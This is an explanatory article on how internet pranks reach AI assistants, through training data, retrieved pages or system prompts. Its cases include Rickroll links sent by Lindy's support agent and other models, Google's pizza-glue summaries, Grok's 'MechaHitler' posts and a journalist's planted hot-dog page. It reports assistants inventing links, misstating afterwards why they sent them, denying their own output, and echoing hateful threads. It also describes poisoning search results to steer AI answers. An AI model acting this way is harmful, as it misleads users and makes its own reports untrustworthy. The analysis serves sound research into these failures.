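# How internet pranks and trolling in training data affect AI assistants

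## How web jokes get into an assistant

Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text on the web, which includes a lot of jokes. Some of those jokes are at the reader's expense, such as bait links (links that jokingly promise one thing and open another), ruinous advice in a helpful tone, and insults written to start a fight. Models train on this material alongside encyclopedias and repair manuals, and companies then train the same models to be helpful. Occasionally an assistant seems to repeat a prank from its training data, as when a company's assistant sent a customer the music video of the "Rickroll", the best-known bait link. Whether such an answer came from the training data is harder to establish than it looks, because an assistant can arrive at it in several ways.

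### From web text to assistant

A language model predicts the next token. Tokens are chunks of text, most of them whole words and the rest fragments. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the beginning of a document, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually follows, computes a penalty of −log p, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that penalty slightly smaller. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 when p is 1% and about 0.7 when p is 50%. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the sentence is true or whether its writer meant it.

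Pretraining repeats this exercise over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly archives billions of web pages; developers clean up its archive and add computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. The exact mix is secret for most commercial models. However, Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection behind the first OLMo models from the research institute AI2, is public, and Barolo puts Common Crawl's share of it at 85.3%. Companies that release a model's weights for download often keep the data secret, so outsiders can run the model but can't check whether a particular joke thread was in its training set.

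Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. It will complete a half-finished news story or add posts to a forum thread. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply.

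Instruction tuning makes a model behave more dependably as an assistant. The term loosely covers several kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model again learns to predict tokens, but in example conversations where the assistant answers well. Preference optimisation takes pairs of answers to the same request and shifts the model towards the one that a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Developers combine these methods in different ways. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six open models, gives the sequence for OLMo 2 7B as fine-tuning, preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning, while the developers of Apertus 1.5 8B put reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and added another alignment stage at the end. Both sequences adjust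 the base model's weights without resetting them first, which is why anything learned in pretraining could survive.

The last ingredient, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a block of standing instructions that the operator (the business that deploys the model) places ahead of the conversation, and most assistants run with one. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a documentation page, describes the one in its Claude apps as supplying current information and encouraging certain behaviours at the start of every conversation. A customer service bot's instructions, which the customer usually can't see, can be quite specific. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its models should behave, gives the example of an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the current weather.

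### A joke reply as a training example

Windows needs a folder called System32 to run. *Delete System32*, an entry on the internet culture site Know Your Meme, traces the fame of a prank about the folder to the anonymous forum 4chan in late 2006, though the prank had probably been going around since the early 2000s. Posters told newcomers, "Delete System32, your computer will go much faster", and others repeated the advice.

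Suppose a newcomer asked a forum how to speed up an old laptop, someone replied "Delete System32 and your computer will go faster", and a web crawler later archived the thread as training data. When the model reaches the word "Delete", it may give high probability to "temporary" or "unused", because sincere advice about slow laptops often continues that way. But the next word is "System32", so the training program adjusts the weights to make that word more likely there. The rest of the sentence adds very little to the model's prediction error, since honest advice also ends by promising a faster computer. If five more posters repeat the line, the program makes five more adjustments in roughly the same direction.

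Pranks are awkward training data because they look like sincere help, as they must to fool anyone. Pretraining text doesn't label them as jokes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the more general point that this text has no "true/false" labels, only examples of fluent language.

Reddit users sometimes end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and researchers have used the marker to collect sarcastic comments in bulk. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017), which describes one such collection, warns that many users don't know the marker or don't bother with it, and that others use it only when the sarcasm isn't otherwise obvious. Pranksters also have good reason to leave it out, since it would give away the prank. Even when the marker is present, it comes at the end, so a model that predicts text from left to right has already predicted the whole joke before reaching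 it.

People fall for these pranks too. HuffPost UK's *The 'System32' False Virus Hoax Is Back* reported that non-experts who read the posts followed them and deleted the files. In 2014, a fake advert styled like corporate advertising announced "Wave", a supposed iPhone feature for charging the phone in a microwave oven. According to Engadget's *LAPD warning iPhone owners not to microwave their handsets* (2014), the hoax spread so widely that the Los Angeles police posted a copy of the advert with "Hoax" written across it.

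Even without a label, the forum's name and the replies underneath give a model clues. More importantly, the web also contains the Know Your Meme entry, the HuffPost warning and the police notice. A model that has also trained on those pages has learned to predict "Delete System32" in one kind of document and "this is a hoax" in another. Which one an assistant produces depends on the kind of text its answer resembles, and instruction tuning is supposed to push every answer towards what a knowledgeable, well-meaning person would write.

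### What can persist

"The model picked up a prank" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

The narrowest thing an assistant can learn from a web joke is an exact string. The clearest example is a bait link, such as the Rickroll address. If any character is wrong, the link opens a different video or nothing at all, so an assistant that produces a working one without looking it up has almost certainly reproduced text from its training data.

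A manner of speaking is much harder to trace. Suppose someone asks an assistant which cable fits a monitor, and the assistant first asks whether they have considered reading the box. That sentence may appear nowhere in the training data. The model would instead have learned a way of talking to people from thousands of threads. Marks and colleagues offer a possible explanation. To continue a forum discussion accurately, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and personalities. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas, and hypothesize that instruction tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is broadly right, the model can still simulate the sarcastic regular from a hardware forum, and the practical question is what would make it do so.

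Training data also teaches an assistant about pranks, so that it can recognise one, explain it or warn somebody off. Most developers and users want this. A person who has just read that System32 is a virus, and asks whether to delete it, needs an assistant whose training data included the hoax. Removing every mention of the hoax from the data might leave the model less able to warn against it. An assistant trained on many examples of fake advice also has a better chance of spotting new pranks. The same knowledge has less welcome uses, such as writing a new prank on request, and memes are inappropriate in a bank's support chat. Counting how often a model mentions Rickrolls or System32 is not very informative by itself, because the count includes warnings as well as pranks.

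### Weights, retrieved pages and prompts

Suppose an assistant tells someone to charge a phone in the microwave. A screenshot of that answer is compatible with three quite different histories.

The advice could come from the model's weights. In that case, the training data contained copies of the fake advert, instruction tuning failed to suppress the advice, and the model can produce it without any outside source.

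The hoax could also come from a page that the assistant retrieved while answering. Many assistants search the web when they get a question and pass the results to the model as extra text. If one of those results repeats the hoax, the model may paraphrase it, even if nothing about "Wave" was in its training data. Anthropic classes search results as "conversational inputs", separate from the instructions of the people Claude works for, and asks Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites and to treat any commands inside such material as information. These failures still depend partly on the model's weights, because spotting a joke on a retrieved page takes the knowledge about pranks that pretraining is supposed to provide.

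An assistant may also give a joke answer because someone requested one in the prompt. An operator may have set up a comedy character, or a user may have asked for the worst phone tips imaginable and then cropped the request out of the screenshot.

Anyone with full access can tell these apart by running the same model several times with search off and no system prompt, and seeing whether the advice comes back. Dates also help, because a model has a knowledge cutoff, the point at which its developer stopped collecting data. Barolo notes that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a cutoff at the end of September 2024. A joke first posted between the cutoff and the release can't have reached that model through its original training data, so if it shows up in an answer, retrieval or the prompt is the likelier explanation. Outsiders often have only weaker checks. For its current models, Anthropic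 publishes one version of the core system prompt, which applies to some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, where a retrieved joke could appear.

Even a habit that is in the weights need not have come from the web. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this mainly to reinforcement learning, not to pretraining on web text. The reward for sounding nerdy, used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, had favoured answers with creatures in them, and the habit then spread to answers where nobody had selected that personality. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, whereas a general internet trend should have been spread more evenly. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding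 tool Codex to reduce these mentions, and also published a command that launches Codex without the instruction, so how often a user saw goblins depended on the prompt as well as the training.

### Memorisation and attribution

One of the two main ways researchers connect an output to training data is to test for verbatim memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a specific training string word for word. They usually measure it by extraction, which means getting the model to output the string. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two standards. A string is "discoverably" memorised if the model completes it exactly when given the text that preceded it in training, and "extractable" if someone with no access to the training data could construct a prompt that produces it. Neither standard measures how likely an ordinary customer is to encounter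 the string, and that chance could be very small even if the model has stored the string perfectly.

Training data attribution methods score training examples by their contribution to a given output. They don't need the output to match anything word for word, so they can in principle handle a sarcastic tone as well as a link. The most direct method would be to retrain the model without one example and measure the change, called the leave-one-out effect. Xiong and colleagues note that retraining once per example takes too much computing, so researchers train a smaller number of models that each omit a subset of the data. Influence functions are formulas that estimate the change without any retraining. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, list dataset curation and interpretability among the uses of attribution, but Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in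 Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call identifying which data most influenced an output a fundamental open problem.

Popular pranks are especially hard to trace to individual training pages. If ten thousand pages contain the same bait link, removing one of them and retraining the model would change almost nothing. Every page would therefore get a leave-one-out score near zero, even though removing all ten thousand might eliminate the link from the model's answers.

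## Assistants that send the Rickroll link

The Rickroll is a bait link that opens the music video of Rick Astley's 1987 song "Never Gonna Give You Up". It grew out of "duckrolling", a 2006 joke on 4chan in which an interesting-sounding link opened a picture of a duck on wheels. In 2007 the first trailer for *Grand Theft Auto IV* drew so many visitors that the game company's website crashed. Shawn Cotter, a 4chan user, posted a link to Astley's video that he presented as a link to the trailer. Pranksters have since used the video in many other bait links, and by July 2021 its official YouTube upload had passed a billion views.

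### The Lindy incident

Lindy, whose customers build AI agents for jobs such as answering email and scheduling meetings, uses one of its own agents for customer support. In August 2024 a customer asked for video tutorials. Lindy didn't have any, but the agent replied with a link to a "comprehensive video tutorial". The link led to the Astley video, as PC Gamer's *I can't decide whether I want this AI customer service chatbot Rickrolling users...* describes.

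Flo Crivello, Lindy's founder, posted a screen recording on X on 19 August. According to Futurism's *Literally f\*cking Rickrolling our customers*, Crivello was delighted that Lindy's support agent had sent a customer a video, and then remembered that there was no video to send. He retold the story on Latent Space's podcast *Agents @ Work*. Lindy's staff, who check the agent's emails, clicked on the Rickroll link and sent a correction before the customer had opened the first message.

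Accounts differ on how often this happened. Futurism mentions one other occurrence, for a total of two. On the podcast, Crivello said he checked the logs after his post went viral and a database query turned up "three or four" more, for a total of four or five. The later figure is probably more accurate because it came from a search. Neither account gives the number of customers who asked for a video, so the rate is unknown.

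It is also unclear which model wrote the email. On the podcast, Crivello showed that each step of a Lindy agent can run on a different model, and his examples used Claude for one step and GPT-4 Turbo for another. He praised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said Lindy didn't use GPT-4o, but none of this identifies the model behind the support agent in August. PC Gamer raised the possibility that the incident was a publicity stunt, and the public evidence, which all comes from Crivello, can't rule that out. But nobody would have needed to stage it, because several models have sent other people the same link.

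### One line in the system prompt

Crivello's fix was to add a line to the system prompt that every Lindy agent shares, telling the agents not to Rickroll people. By the time of the podcast, that prompt ran to more than 4,000 tokens. As Crivello described it, the new line relied on the model's knowledge of what a Rickroll is and didn't list forbidden addresses. That knowledge was supposed to stop the model from producing the exact URL it had picked up from the same prank.

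Crivello said that this solved the problem across the board. He gave no counts from before and after, though, and with only four or five known cases, a few months without another wouldn't prove much. Lindy has also made real video tutorials since then, so the agent now has real videos to send. The line doesn't stop the agent from promising a video that doesn't exist and inventing some other address for it. That would embarrass Lindy less but wouldn't help the customer any more. A filter that blocked every link outside the company's own list would have caught both the Rickroll link and invented addresses.

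One of the podcast's hosts asked how anyone could have thought to test for this in advance, and Crivello agreed that it was hard. Lindy's answer was a tool that turns any logged conversation into a repeatable test with one click, but this helps only after the first customer has received the link.

### Six models in November 2024, and some anecdotes

In November 2024 a blogger asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model running on a home computer, for help with yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos. The blogger noticed that the sample link in the answer was the Rickroll, and then tried five other models.

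Google's Gemma 2 27B did the same thing, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave almost exactly the same answer as Gemma. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B also gave the link but added, unprompted, that something was wrong with it. Its explanation of the problem was incorrect, and adding a line break to the end of the prompt changed its answer.

The two larger commercial models needed more prompting before they produced the Rickroll link. GPT-4o offered a montage of oddly satisfying clips, but its link led to a TED talk about body language. When the blogger asked it for several links from memory, four worked and one didn't. It produced the Rickroll only after the blogger went back to a simpler request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first refused to give any link, then gave a correctly labelled link to something else, and then produced the Rickroll when the blogger phrased the request as a simple coding task.

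All six models could produce the address, but the test doesn't measure how often they do. The blogger changed the prompts from one model to the next and kept going until the link turned up, and the write-up doesn't include repeated trials. The most informative result may be the side observation that the three local models and GPT-4o mini mostly made up gibberish addresses when the blogger asked for other videos.

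The other reports are anecdotes. In May 2023 the education professor Punya Mishra asked ChatGPT, through a video plugin, for a transcript of one of his own talks. The text was wrong, and when he complained, ChatGPT replied that it had mixed up the video IDs and given him the transcript of "Never Gonna Give You Up". In *I asked an AI for a cat video. It rickrolled me* (2025), a newsletter writer at Outlier, a company that pays people to help train AI, describes asking a prerelease model called Nimbus to "include a cat video or something". The model wrote a cheerful heading and attached the Rickroll.

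The forum user litchralee shared an undated post, apparently by the technology writer Mike Masnick, about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent had built a dummy page for a project involving videos and filled it with made-up content and two video links. Both links were Rickrolls labeled as something else.

Nobody seems to have published a similar link test on the models of 2026. Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, an informal poll by an AI vendor, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a line of the song. After some discussion, all six chose the next line of the lyrics as the right response. This confirms that recent models recognize the joke, but it doesn't show which link they would send a customer when there is no tutorial to share.

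### The likeliest continuation

According to Futurism, Crivello explained that the model repeatedly predicts the most likely next piece of text. A sentence that promises a video is likely to be followed by a YouTube address, and the first part of that address is followed by a video code. Web addresses that stop halfway are very rare in training data, so once the model has started one, it has to produce some code.

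A YouTube video's code has 11 characters, each from a set of 64 (capital and small letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore). That allows 64^11, or about 7 × 10^19, codes. The Rickroll's is dQw4w9WgXcQ. Nothing in those characters refers to Astley or to music, so a model can produce the code only if it has memorised it.

An example with invented numbers shows why this code has such an advantage. Suppose the Rickroll makes up 0.1% of the links that follow a promise of a video, and the model reproduces this share exactly. Suppose also that the model has memorized no other code, so it spreads the remaining 99.9% evenly over all the other possible codes. Each of those codes then has a probability of about 1.4 × 10^-20. The Rickroll's probability is only one in a thousand, but that is more than 10^16 times the probability of any other code.

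A model doesn't choose the whole code at once, however. It writes one token at a time, and if each character counts as a token, the same invented shares give these probabilities:

| Position in the code | Chance of the Rickroll's character | Chance of each other character |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (d) | 1.66% | 1.56% |
| 2nd (Q) | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 3rd (w) | 80.7% | 0.3% |
| 4th (4) | 99.6% | less than 0.01% |

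The first character is almost a tie. But once the code begins "dQ", most of the remaining probability belongs to the Rickroll, and after "dQw" there is hardly any competition. (Real tokens often cover several characters, which would shorten the process. One of the podcast's hosts wondered whether the entire code might be a single token, and then thought it probably wasn't.)

The link the assistant sends depends on how the software picks from these probabilities. If it always takes the most likely token, it sends the Rickroll every time. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it sends the Rickroll once in a thousand attempts and otherwise sends some other code, nearly always a dead one. Many systems use a setting called temperature to get behaviour between these two. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to total 100%, which favours the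 most likely token. With the numbers above, the Rickroll would appear about once in 200 attempts.

The blogger's results suggest that 0.1% is too low for some real models, or that the software strongly favoured the most likely token. Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o mini all seem to have given the link straight away. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance of all three doing it would be one in a billion.

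The high share makes sense because the link has "pretended to be so many things", as one of the hosts on Latent Space pointed out. A link to an ordinary hit song mostly appears near the song's title, so a model learns to predict it there. Pranksters have put the Rickroll after promises of trailers, leaked albums and cat videos, which teaches a model that it can follow almost anything. The link is also common in computer code. The blogger found more than 91,000 occurrences of the video code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. Many of those are presumably sample links in tests and documentation, with no joke to explain. That may be why a coding request succeeded with Claude when direct requests had failed.

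This account fits the evidence, but no published study seems to have traced any of these outputs to particular training documents. A correct code doesn't show which pages the model learned it from, or how many copies the model had to see to learn it. Researchers have studied the question of how many copies are needed, using Reddit links in GPT-2. Outsiders also can't search for the code in the training sets of the blogger's six models, because those sets aren't public.

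### A joke or a filled gap

People who receive one of these links naturally wonder whether the model was joking. PC Gamer's writer thought it wasn't, arguing that irony requires self-awareness. We can test this without deciding whether models are self-aware, because joking and filling in a missing link would produce different patterns. If models were joking, they should sometimes send the Rickroll even when they have a real link available, and they should play other pranks too. If they were filling in a missing link, the Rickroll should appear mostly when they have no real address to give, and they should make up ordinary links when there is no famous one to use.

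Most of the evidence favours the gap explanation. Lindy had no tutorial to link to, and a dummy page has no real videos. Many cat videos exist, but a model may not remember the exact code of any of them. GPT-4o remembered some working addresses, and it was harder to get it to send the Rickroll link than the smaller models, which wrote gibberish when the Rickroll didn't fit.

Models also invent links where there is no prank to copy. Nieman Lab reported in 2024 that ChatGPT was making up addresses for *Business Insider* investigations and sending some readers to error pages, even though the publication had a partnership with OpenAI. The programming site Red Blob Games has a notice for visitors whom ChatGPT sent to an article that was never written. In an early thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't text-davinci-003 return valid YouTube or TikTok video hyperlinks?*, one reply warns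 that the model will invent an address for any video that wasn't extremely popular. The reply uses the real Rickroll link as its example of an invented address, which makes the thread another page containing that video's code.

An assistant can disguise a Rickroll link by accident, although the disguise is the strongest argument for reading the links as a joke. The links appeared under labels such as "comprehensive video tutorial", as they do in the prank. But in Markdown, the simple formatting language that many assistants use, a link's label comes before its address. The model has already written "video tutorial" when it needs a code for the address, and whatever code it then produces will appear under that label.

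An intermediate possibility is that the model is continuing a pattern from its training data, where thousands of Rickrolls put this address after a false label, much as it might simulate a forum prankster in the persona account of Marks and colleagues. The prank's form would then have shaped the output even though nothing in the model had planned to fool a customer. Researchers could separate this from plain frequency by testing whether models are as likely to put false labels on another video code that is about as common on the web but has no joke attached, though nobody appears to have tried.

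### Asking the model why

When the Outlier writer asked Nimbus whether it was aware of the Rickroll, Nimbus answered that the link "was meant as a playful nod to internet culture", apologised, and offered a real cat video.

The apology is weak evidence that the model had been joking. The model generated it the same way it generated the link, by predicting what should come next. By then the conversation contained the address and a question that called it a Rickroll, which is enough for a model to write such an apology. The text doesn't record why the model chose the code in that address. A model might in principle recover something about its earlier processing, since it rereads the conversation with the same weights, but the exchange with Nimbus doesn't test for that.

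Outlier could also display the reasoning that Nimbus wrote before its apology, a four-step plan for handling the situation. Nimbus wrote it after the complaint, so it reveals little about what happened before the link. In a follow-up comparison with GPT-5, Nimbus first gave a different address, supposedly a cat video, as the one it had sent, and acknowledged the mismatch only when the writer prompted it again. It can't have both planted the Rickroll as a joke and mistaken it for a cat video. Outlier itself judged that follow-up to be a hallucination.

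Chatbots can also deny writing something they did write. Dent (2026), in *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist*, reported that the chatbot on America.gov would write a remixed version of the poem that ends Minecraft and then deny having done it.

An easy check would be to give a different model the Nimbus conversation, up to the writer's question, and ask it to reply. If that model also described the link as a playful nod, the explanation would not depend on any memory of making the joke. An even more useful test would be to run the original request a few hundred times with search off and count the Rickrolls, the dead links and the links that lead to cats.

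## Jokes read from the web at answer time: Google's pizza glue and Grok

A model that writes the Rickroll video's 11-character code without searching must have it in its weights, but an assistant can also find prank advice on a web page while answering. Google's advice to put glue on pizza and the chatbot Grok's antisemitic outburst are two of the best-known failures that people have blamed on training data. There is good evidence that both came from web content read at answer time instead.

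### Glue on pizza

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that appear above the links in Google Search. Google opened them to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Soon afterwards, people shared a summary about keeping cheese on a pizza, which suggested that "you can also add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. 404 Media traced the idea to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

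Training data was an obvious possible cause, since Google had a $60-million-a-year deal with Reddit. 404 Media presented the glue answer as what Google had got for its money. Daily Dot described the deal as a supply of training material and recalled that Reddit users had planned in February to feed fake posts to AI. The glue joke can't have been part of that plan, because it was about a decade older than the deal.

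Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave a different explanation in Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of that month. Google's ordinary ranking systems look for relevant pages in its web index, and a customised language model then writes a summary. Google designed the feature to show only information that the top results support. For this reason, Reid wrote, the summaries generally don't make things up the way chatbots do. She wrote that they usually go wrong because the system misreads the question or the language of a page, or because there are few good pages to find.

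That design doesn't protect against a joke that appears in the top results. A forum thread about sliding cheese is a good match for a question about sliding cheese, and Reid defended forums as a source of first-hand information. The system found a relevant thread but failed to recognize that one of the replies was a joke.

Reid's other example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had ever asked it or written a serious answer, which makes it what search specialists call a data void. A satirical article did cover the subject, and a geological software company had republished it on its website. The AI Overview linked to that copy. A reader might have recognised the satire in its original setting, but a geology company's website makes it look more reliable.

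This is Google's account of its own product, but one outside observation supports it. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) reported The Verge's finding that Google still gave the glue advice when people asked how much glue to add to a pizza, now citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco. That article was at most a few weeks old, so the system had almost certainly retrieved it when answering. The model may also have trained on the original Reddit comment, which might have made it more likely to repeat the advice. Nobody outside Google could test that, but retrieval is enough to explain the answer.

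Google made more than a dozen changes. Reid's post lists better detection of nonsensical questions, less satire and humour in the summaries, and limits on using forum posts where they could give misleading advice. Google also stopped showing summaries for some kinds of question where they weren't helping. All of these changes affect which pages the system uses and when it answers, and none removes Reddit from the model's training data.

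Reid also reported that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries with an AI Overview. That rate counts harmful or obscene summaries and leaves out those that were only absurd, so it doesn't measure how often jokes got through. She also warned that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

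### Grok's instructions and other people's posts

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People on the social network X can bring it into a conversation by tagging its account. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the 1992 game *Wolfenstein 3D*. xAI switched off the account's replies later that day.

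xAI's explanation, which appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blamed a software update from the night before. For 16 hours, the update added a set of outdated instructions to the ones Grok normally received. To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the behaviour changes. The company named three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

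According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to prioritize matching the earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly, so it reinforced those posts when they were hateful. The company also said the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model. By this account, the outburst came from the prompt and from posts that Grok read while answering.

Outsiders suspected other causes. Before xAI explained what had happened, Solomon Messing of New York University said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He was responding to speculation about a different line in the prompt, which xAI had just deleted, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. He added that it was hard to be sure without knowing what was in the training data. In *Will the real MechaHitler please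 stand up?*, the newsletter writer Max Read guessed that a badly worded prompt and new training data had both contributed, and that Grok was also imitating Musk.

According to CBS News, several users pointed out that Grok had misidentified a person who may not have existed, and that it appeared to be taking information from far-right troll accounts. This fits xAI's account of the role of users' posts. However, the historian Angus Johnston objected, pointing to a widely shared thread in which the bigotry began with Grok, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

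Johnston's example counts against the claim that Grok was merely echoing the thread. It counts less against the claim about the instructions, since the line about giving offence could have affected Grok's replies without any hateful posts to copy. The ablations are the most direct evidence anyone has offered, but xAI's statement gives no figures for them, and outsiders can't repeat them on the July system. The training data is no easier to check. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a score of zero for disclosing which user data went into its models.

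Even if xAI is entirely right about the cause, Grok's weights still mattered. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Messing argued that a model with no hateful text in its pretraining would probably not produce any, and researchers have found toxic characters inside another model, GPT-4o. The instructions and the posts may have brought out something Grok had already learned.

### Grok searches for its surname

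xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same week as the outburst. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one. The search turned up a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler", which led to what xAI called "undesirable results".

Grok had thus supplied the material for a joke that a later version of Grok treated as factual. The same thing had happened with Google's glue advice when articles mocking the advice became sources for it.

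xAI's remedy was an addition to the system prompt. It told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. Like Lindy's one-line ban on Rickrolls, this left the weights alone. It may also work less well over time, because a model that trains on web text from after July 2025 can learn the meme in pretraining, and then it doesn't need to search for it.

### A hot-dog champion in 2026

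Early in 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether AI assistants would still repeat a planted joke. He published an article on his personal website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* recounts that he claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it, though Gizmodo couldn't tell whether Claude had detected the joke or hadn't found the page.

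A day is far too short for a company to train and release a new model, so the claim must have come from retrieval. This was also an easy case because the subject was a data void, meaning that no other pages competed with Germain's.

In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described planting a second article, about traffic police who hula-hoop. The interviewer searched for the subject during the conversation, and an AI Overview presented two officers he had invented as real. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take his hot-dog-eating title with her own article and failed. Germain said this was because several pages now repeated his claim, including his BBC article debunking it.

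Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT made up a hypothetical ranking, and when Gizmodo pressed it for real information, it described Germain's title as misleading or humorous and linked to his page. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had changed something, though the assistants could also have been reading the new articles about the hoax.

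In May 2026 Google changed its spam policy to count attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search as spam. It may lower the ranking of sites that do this or remove them from results. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Google called the change a clarification of rules it already enforced. The policy fits Germain's page better than the glue joke, whose writer was amusing other Reddit users and not trying to manipulate a search engine.

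Deceptive pages were still reaching assistants in November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, described a study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. These rates don't apply to jokes, because fraudsters have more reason than pranksters to keep trying.

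### A test for telling the routes apart

A tester with access to the model can separate these routes by asking the same question under different conditions. The tester first asks it many times in the original setup, saving every page the assistant retrieves, to measure how often the joke appears. The tester then asks it with search off and the original system prompt, and again with search on and a neutral system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

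| Joke with search off? | Joke with a neutral prompt? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | A retrieved page supplied it |
| Yes | No | The prompt supplied it or brought it out of the weights |
| No | No | It took both the page and the prompt |
| Yes | Yes | The weights are enough, or the page and the prompt can each produce it alone |

To settle the last row, the tester can run the model again with search off and the neutral prompt. If the joke still appears, the model can produce it from its weights. For Grok, the tester would also have to remove the earlier posts in the thread, since the model receives them as input even when it doesn't search. If xAI's account is right, threads that were already hateful should give the result in the third row, and Johnston's thread, which had nothing hateful to copy, should give the result in the second.

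A joke can seem to have vanished if testers repeat a question too few times. If the joke appears in 10% of answers, testers have about a 12% chance of not seeing it in 20 attempts, and about a 4% chance in 30.

Turning search off can also change more than the tester intends. The model may answer more cautiously without search, or it may have learned the joke in training but repeat it only when a retrieved page contains it. It also helps to keep search on and edit the retrieved page. If the tester changes "glue" to "candle wax" and the assistant recommends candle wax, it is following the page. Outsiders can't turn retrieval off in AI Overviews, because the feature is built around search results. Testing a newer model doesn't show where the original one got the joke, because the newer model may have trained on the 2024 news coverage of pizza glue even if the original got it only from a search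 result.

The neutral prompt has a similar weakness. Replacing the operator's instructions removes safeguards along with whatever caused the joke, so a new failure might appear for a different reason. Outsiders often can't see the original instructions, so they can't restore them one line at a time, as xAI could.

If the assistant still gives the joke with search off and a neutral prompt, testing its base model can help show which stage of training produced it. The tester has to format the question as a dialogue with an assistant. If the base model gives the same joke, pretraining is the likelier source, especially if the wording is distinctive. A vaguely similar joke is weaker evidence, since the model may be generating a new joke in the style of a forum. If only the finished assistant gives the joke, instruction tuning may have introduced it, as it did with OpenAI's goblins, or may have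 made a rare response common. Companies seldom release the base models behind their commercial assistants, so outsiders can usually run this test only on open models such as Llama.

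## Reddit links in GPT-2 and the effect of repetition

Researchers don't yet know how many copies of the Rickroll link a model needs in its training data to reproduce it. They could measure this for some other links in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), because one page in that model's training data repeated some links hundreds of times and others only a few times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. Later work has replaced that threshold with curves that depend on model size, the prompt and the amount of other training data.

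### Thirteen links on a Pastebin page

OpenAI collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text by following links that Reddit users had posted. One of the pages was a text dump on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. It listed the same discussion threads repeatedly because its creator wanted to tag Reddit users who posted often on certain topics. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, used the repeated links as a natural experiment. Each link led to a thread on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and ended with a six-character ID and a title. The ID was random, so if GPT-2 produced a complete link, that was good evidence it had memorised it.

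The researchers tested GPT-2 in three sizes. The prompt was the text before each ID on the Pastebin page, consisting of a short piece of formatting code and the start of the link. Each model generated 10,000 continuations, picking tokens at random from the most likely candidates. A link counted as memorised if it appeared exactly in at least one continuation. For links that never appeared, they made the task easier by adding the ID to the prompt and using beam search, which compares several continuations as it generates them.

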